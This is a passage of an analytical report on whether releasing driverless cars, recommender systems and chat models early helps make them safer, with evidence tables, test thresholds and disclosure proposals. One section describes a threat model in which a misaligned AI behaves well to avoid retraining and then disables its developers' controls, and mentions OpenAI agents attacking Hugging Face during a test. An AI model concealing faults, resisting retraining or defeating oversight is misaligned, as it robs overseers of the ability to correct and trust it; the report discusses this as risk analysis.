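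Supporters of early release can reply that strict requirements also cause deaths. If regulators blocked the system in the pedestrian example, 20,000 more people would die each year, and their deaths would matter as much as the pedestrians'. Airbags are a precedent, because early designs endangered some occupants and manufacturers improved them rather than abandoning them. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites estimates that airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by 2009 and had saved 50,457 by 2017.

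That reply is persuasive when the only choice is between release and no release, but a restricted release is usually possible too. When Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, Austin's school district asked the company to keep the cars off the road during school-run hours. Waymo refused. A good overall record did little to justify the refusal, because pausing during those hours would have preserved most of the service's safety benefit while removing most of the risk to children.

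Streetsblog USA's *the false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) criticises the industry's reasoning on similar grounds. In the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The bystander has only two options and knows the outcome of each, whereas a developer has many options and is guessing how many lives will be saved later.

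### People who never agreed to take part

Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a cyclist riding beside a test car has not signed a consent form. In *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, Templeton acknowledges that developers knowingly expose "unwitting members of the public" to some risk. Airbags are a weaker precedent for imposing this risk, because most of the people they endangered were also protected by them.

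The best reply is that all driving exposes others to risk without their consent. Teenagers are more dangerous drivers than adults, but society lets them drive, partly because practice makes them better. On this view, whether driving is acceptable depends on how much risk the driver imposes, so an automated car that imposes less than an ordinary driver wrongs nobody by being on the road.

Koopman disputes the comparison with teenagers because young drivers are a small share of traffic, they mature within a few years, and more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes. If software drove most of a city's cars the way an 18-year-old would, the roads could become more dangerous for a long time, with no guarantee that the software would mature.

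Lack of consent is therefore a serious objection mainly when a system is more dangerous than what it replaces, which is also when its developer most needs to learn from deployment. Users of chat models have chosen to use them, but a child or a person in a manic episode may not understand the risk, and the victim of a fraud written with a chat model never agreed to it.

### Failures that cannot be repaired

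Fixing a system after someone dies may protect others, but it cannot help the person who died. If nobody connects a death with a chatbot's bad medical advice, the developer learns nothing from it that could protect others. A failure can also do most of its damage before anyone can respond. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company withdrew it.

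The extreme case is a failure that leaves nobody able to repair anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that a sufficiently capable AI system would create this danger if it were misaligned, or pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might behave well while developers could still stop it, to avoid being retrained. Its first visible failure could come when it was able to disable their controls, perhaps killing everyone. Records of its earlier good behaviour would then have been misleading.

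Break-even calculations offer little support for early release when a failure could kill everyone. In RAND's scenario, early release saves 1.1 million lives over 50 years. A release with a one in 7,500 chance of killing everyone alive would kill about as many people on average, even without counting future generations, and after such a failure nobody would be left to benefit from a safer system.

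The usual reply is that gradual deployment prepares developers for the dangerous system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that developers can learn beforehand even if they must succeed on the first critical attempt. Weaker systems may show milder versions of the same faults while people can still correct them. OpenAI's argument from continuous progress relies on the same idea.

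Recent incidents give this reply some support. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people could still stop them and investigate. But the attack happened during a test, so it is better evidence for learning from weaker systems than for releasing them to the public.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from systems that people can correct will apply to one that they can't. Past fixes give reason for doubt, since many worked on known cases and failed on slightly different ones. A system that hides its faults would be even harder to fix, because developers would have no failures to study. Gradual deployment can reduce the danger if each step is small and developers stop when they see warning signs, but those signs may not appear in time.

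### Systems without an agreed baseline

The obvious alternative to a driverless car is a person driving the same trip, and official records show roughly how often people crash. But this comparison can be misleading if cheap automated rides encourage more travel. Cars that cause 10% fewer deaths per mile would cause 8% more deaths overall if people travelled 20% more miles.

Chat models have no comparable baseline. Suppose 100,000 people ask one about chest pain, and 40 come to serious harm because it wrongly reassures them. If all of them had searched the web instead, 60 would have been seriously harmed, and if all had called a nurse, 10 would have been. The model therefore prevents 20 serious harms compared with web search but causes 30 more than a nurse would. The harms prevented and caused would balance if 60% of its users would otherwise have searched the web and the rest would have called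 a nurse, but nobody knows the real shares.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) argues that decisions to use AI should depend on what would have happened without it, and names medical chatbots as an area for future work. For many conversations, it is unclear what would have happened. Someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning might otherwise have called a friend, slept, or come to harm alone.

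Whether a recommender system's harm is justified can depend on what the system is compared with and which harm researchers measure. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's algorithm showed people angrier posts, but Facebook's showed them fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. Another possible comparison is with no social media, which would also remove whatever people gain from it. There is no agreed way to weigh a teenager's eating disorder against millions of people keeping in touch with friends.

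Randomised trials such as Instagram's avoid some of these difficulties because they can show that a new version is safer than the old one. But both groups were using the product, so the trials cannot establish whether the harm the old version caused was worth accepting.

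## What findings would show that deploy-to-learn does not work?

Deploy-to-learn would fail if the rate of serious failures per unit of use did not fall however much a developer learned, or if a small trial would have found the same failures before public release. Few published figures can settle either point. Six findings could count against the claim in each of three fields (driverless cars, recommender systems and chat models). That makes 18 questions, and there is enough evidence to answer only four of them.

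### When every outcome counts as success

An operator might say that deployment is making its driverless vans safer. If incidents fall, it can credit what it learned. If they rise, it can point out that the fleet has grown. If a new kind of incident appears, it can say that deployment is meant to reveal such incidents. Each explanation may be true, but if the operator can choose among them after seeing the results, no incident record could count as evidence against its claim.

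OpenAI has come close to this. It presented its long-running model's misbehaviour as support for iterative deployment because staff caught and fixed the problem. The lesson was real, but a company whose models got worse every year would have even more such lessons to report.

The remedy is to write down beforehand what the record should show. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template, which is to count the harmful events per period among a given set of subjects with a given opportunity for harm. For example, an operator could count how many stopped school buses its driverless cars meet in Austin each school term, and how many of those the cars illegally pass. The operator then predicts how the rate will change, such as that it will fall by at least half by next spring. If it falls by only a tenth, the prediction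 has failed, even if the engineers learned other things from the deployment.

The prediction also has to specify what causes the fall, since better sensors or easier streets could produce it too. A developer could train two versions of its next release, one with recent deployment records and one without, and test both on serious incidents that neither was trained on. It could also compare repaired and unrepaired cars during a gradual rollout. This need not delay the repair, since Waymo's first repair to how its cars handle school buses already took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

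### Six findings that would count against the claim

The thresholds below are judgement calls. A regulator or developer could defend others, provided it fixed them before seeing the results.

| Finding | What to measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures stay flat while common ones fall | Both failure rates per unit of exposure, in the same operating domain | Common failures at least halve, and the data rule out a halving of serious ones |
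| Repaired faults come back | Failures per encounter with the situation that triggers them | The rate falls by less than a quarter |
| New kinds of serious failure keep appearing | Serious incidents of a new kind, as a share of all serious incidents and per unit of exposure | Neither figure falls by a quarter while total exposure grows tenfold |
| Developers with less deployment data do as well | Serious failure rates of several developers in the same domain | A developer with a tenth of the data has a rate at most a quarter higher |
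| A limited release or replay test finds the same failures | Share of serious failures in public use that the earlier test had already found | At least 90% |
| Training or ranking by user reactions raises harm | Harm with and without the use of reactions, judged by a standard other than approval | Any increase too large for chance to explain |

The share of serious incidents that are of a new kind can rise even as such incidents become less frequent. Suppose a fleet has ten serious incidents in a year, eight of them of a new kind. Engineers repair every known fault, and the next year, over the same distance, the fleet has four serious incidents, all of a new kind. The share has risen from 80% to 100%, although the number of new-kind incidents has halved. The threshold therefore requires both the share and the frequency to stay high. Good–Turing estimates avoid the problem by using records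 from a period without repairs.

Someone also has to decide, before the incidents happen, what counts as a new kind of fault. Otherwise a developer can describe every recurrence, such as a vehicle driving into a closed lane again, as a new fault.

Comparisons between developers are harder to interpret because companies differ in their sensors, budgets and caution. A latecomer that does well with little data of its own may also have learned from a rival's deployment by studying the rival's recalls.

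To compare a limited test with public use, the developer should record and lock the test's results before the release. Once public use has exposed a fault, it is too easy to find an old recording that would have revealed it. The test must also catch about 30 failures in a row before the developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it finds at least 90% of failures.

Three of these findings could refute the whole claim if they held for most developers in all three fields. If serious failures stayed flat, deployment would make products smoother to use but not much less dangerous. If new kinds of serious failure kept appearing at the same rate, developers would be removing too little of the risk with each lesson. And if limited tests taught developers as much as public use, they could still learn from records but could no longer justify exposing the public to get them.

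The other findings have narrower consequences. If a fault recurs after a repair, that shows that the repair failed, and a long run of such failures discredits that developer's repair process. If companies with little deployment data do as well on safety as rivals with more, extra data adds little safety in that industry. If using people's reactions as a reward in training causes harm, that is a reason to stop rewarding them, but not to stop searching the same records for faults.

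### Results so far

Applying these thresholds to past results is only a rough exercise, since anyone who sets them now already knows those results.

| Finding | Driverless cars | Recommender systems | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures flat, common ones falling | Unmeasured: too few serious crashes | Unmeasured: averages hide the gravest harms | Unmeasured: no rate of serious harm per user |
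| Repaired faults come back | Unmeasured: no published count of encounters | Not met: YouTube's conspiracy recommendations rebounded, but to 40% below their earlier level | Not met: OpenAI estimated 65% fewer poor replies about suicide and self-harm |
| New kinds keep appearing | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Less data, equal safety | Unmeasured: most companies withhold mileage | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
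| Limited tests find the same failures | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured: OpenAI's forecasts covered mostly common failures |
| User reactions raise harm | Unmeasured: no published example | Met: Twitter's engagement ranking chose angrier, more hostile tweets | Met: Meta's chatbot scored lower on safety when it trained on hearts |

The "not met" results modestly support deploy-to-learn, because those repairs brought some improvement. But OpenAI made its estimate soon after the update, and emotional reliance, which the same update was meant to reduce, more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A repair therefore needs checking for longer than a few weeks. The "met" results concern hostility and safety scores, not deaths or injuries.

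Limited evidence points toward an answer in some of the cases that have not been measured. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, which suggests its later repairs worked. Waymo is ahead of Tesla despite having driven far fewer miles, which suggests a developer can do as well with less data, but that comparison does not meet the threshold without failure rates that can be compared between the two companies.

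### How many miles would a test need?

The most important cell for driverless cars will probably stay blank for years. Waymo's fleet has about 0.01 serious-injury or fatal crashes per million miles. Suppose Waymo predicts that its repairs will halve this rate and compares two periods of T million miles each.

Waymo models its crash counts with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the true rates in the two periods are λ₁ and λ₂, the difference between the measured rates therefore has a standard error of:

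√((λ₁ + λ₂)/T)

To pass the usual 5% significance test, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors, making 2.80 in all. Solving for T gives:

T = 2.80² × (λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₁ − λ₂)²

With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, T is about 4,700, so each period needs about 4.7 billion miles. The table converts these distances into time at Waymo's pace of about four million miles a week.

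| Outcome | Crashes per million miles now | Miles per period to detect a halving | Time per period at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 70 million | 4 months |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 160 million | 9 months |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 4.7 billion | Over 22 years |

For any halving of the failure rate, the formula simplifies to about 47/λ₁. A developer therefore needs about 47 failures in the earlier period and 24 in the later one, whatever kind of failure it is counting. Waymo has had three serious-injury crashes in its whole driverless history. With so few crashes, the rate of 0.01 per million miles is also uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.032, which would put the requirement between about 1.5 billion and 21 billion miles.

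Waymo needed far fewer miles to show that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because the gap is about twentyfold and the human rate is known precisely from billions of miles of driving.

To refute deploy-to-learn, the data must be precise enough to exclude the improvement that the developer predicted. Failing to detect an improvement is not enough. If Waymo's rate really stayed at 0.01, 4.7 billion miles in each period would rule out a halving about nine times in ten. Waymo drove 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, which is far too few for this test.

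A fleet ten times larger would need a little over two years per period. But by then the company would have changed its software, its cars and the streets they drive on, so the comparison might still be weak evidence about learning from use.

A single repair is much easier to test, because a good one should remove nearly all the failures it targets. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 19 of the first 10,000 stopped school buses it meets, and five of the next 10,000 after a repair. If the repair had done nothing, a drop this large would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. A few months of driving in one city could provide this evidence if the operator published how many stopped school buses its cars had met.

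### Can near misses stand in for crashes?

Near misses are far more frequent than serious crashes, so they could shorten the wait. Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, used SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving. It contained about 115 near-crashes for every severe crash in which the driver ran into the vehicle ahead, but only about 16 for every severe crash involving a turn across another vehicle's path.

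If Waymo's cars had 115 near misses for every serious-injury crash, and the two fell in proportion, the company could use near misses to detect a halving of the crash rate in about 41 million miles, or ten weeks of driving. With 16 near misses per crash, it would need about 17 months. But these ratios come from human drivers, and the ratio for software may be quite different.

Because the ratios differ so much, the total number of near-crashes can also move in the opposite direction from the number of severe crashes. In this invented example, a new system halves the near-crashes in which it closes on the vehicle ahead but doubles those in which it turns across traffic. The example uses the SHRP2 ratios to estimate the number of severe crashes.

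| | Near-crashes, old system | Near-crashes, new system | Severe crashes, old system | Severe crashes, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing on the vehicle ahead | 1,150 | 575 | 10 | 5 |
| Turning across traffic | 160 | 320 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,310 | 895 | 20 | 25 |

Near-crashes fall by 32%, while severe crashes rise by 25%. Bärgman and colleagues recommend giving each type of situation its own multiplier, which would correct this error. They warn that another error may remain, because a system can prevent near-crashes while creating more severe crashes of the same type. For example, a car might keep a careful distance in traffic but occasionally fail to detect a stationary lorry and hit it at full speed, with few near-crashes beforehand to reveal the problem.

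Near misses are also hard to define. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept the same speed and direction. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds are ambiguous, since many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It concludes that such measures can rank situations by severity but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk. A developer could also improve its score by having its vehicles leave bigger gaps in ordinary traffic, without reducing the errors that kill people.

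Researchers disagree about how well near-crashes represent crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP2 and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It found near-crashes useful for studying events of moderate and high severity, but said that their validity for extreme crashes needs more work. Jonasson and a co-author, using a smaller study of 100 cars, found a severe discrepancy between rear-end near-crashes and rear-end crashes.

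Near misses are therefore most useful for testing a particular repair, where they have the same cause as the crashes it is meant to prevent. If cars keep edging past stopped school buses after a repair meant to stop this, the repair has failed, even if nobody has been injured. A drop in the total number of near misses is much weaker evidence that deaths have fallen.

### What incident counts can and cannot show

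For a chat model, a near miss is a dangerous reply that the user does not act on. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count such replies in conversations where Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the model encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

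The number of bad replies rose by two thirds, while their share of all replies nearly halved. The researchers sort such trends into four groups according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are growing. They call this one "mitigating" because more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave that label a probability of 58.6% and put the chance that harm per exposure was rising at 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% covers cases where the trend was too unclear to classify.

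A test of deploy-to-learn needs to separate harm from exposure in this way, but the inputs here are weak. The researchers found no direct count of bad replies, so they took the proportions from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately challenging conversations, and applied them to every company's chat models. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore an average of OpenAI's test results, weighted by estimated use. It is not independent evidence that ordinary conversations became safer, and the label does not indicate whether deployment data caused the change.

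Public incident databases are worse. In the AI Incident Database, which collects mostly news reports, the researchers found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries involved two harmful conversations and the 2025 entries involved between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one of which covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so a company's disclosure appeared as a large increase in harm.

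Even where reporting is better, the database misses most of what happens. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month of driverless-car incidents into one of six phases, from no known incidents to rare and well-controlled ones, first using the database and then using the collisions that companies must report to California. The two results matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies reported at least one collision every month.

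### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can run most of these tests only if they know how much people used the system. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated cars, but not the miles the cars drove or whether a person was supervising. Among other companies' vehicles, IIHS identified 70 crashes that someone would probably have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate from them. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

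When disclosure is voluntary, companies also have a reason to stay silent, because only those that disclose open themselves to criticism of their crash rates. Requiring every company to disclose would remove that reason.

Such a rule may be possible. NHTSA is seeking to keep its crash-reporting order in force, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* backs a three-year extension. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking to identify metrics that predict and track the safety of driverless cars. Mileage and counts of dangerous encounters would be obvious candidates for those metrics.

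Written accounts of crashes aren't enough on their own. Jang used a language model to classify whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police, based on the companies' written accounts. The model misclassified 17.9% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed as not serious enough, because the accounts didn't mention the airbag. The companies had recorded it in a separate field of the same report. Regulators therefore need standard data fields, and preferably video, as well as a written account.

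The law requires less for chat models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act makes some developers report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires public disclosure, and a single death after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably fall outside both.

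Different systems would need different disclosures:

- Operators of driverless cars would publish miles by month, city and software version, and say how many had passengers on board. They would also count encounters with known hazards, such as stopped school buses and construction zones.
- Recommender platforms would report harmful views by age group and among the most exposed users, and compare them with a group that did not receive the safety changes.
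- Developers of chat models would give the starting failure rate along with any percentage improvement, and report how many planted failures their monitors catch.
- All of them would keep a dated list of repairs, naming the failure that each one is meant to prevent.

Companies could reasonably object that some of this would reveal trade secrets or private conversations. An independent auditor could see the underlying records and publish only the rates.

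Even full disclosure would not cover deliberate misuse well. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not report failed attempts, so nobody knows how many there were. For those dangers, the time experts need to defeat a safeguard may remain a better measure than incident counts.
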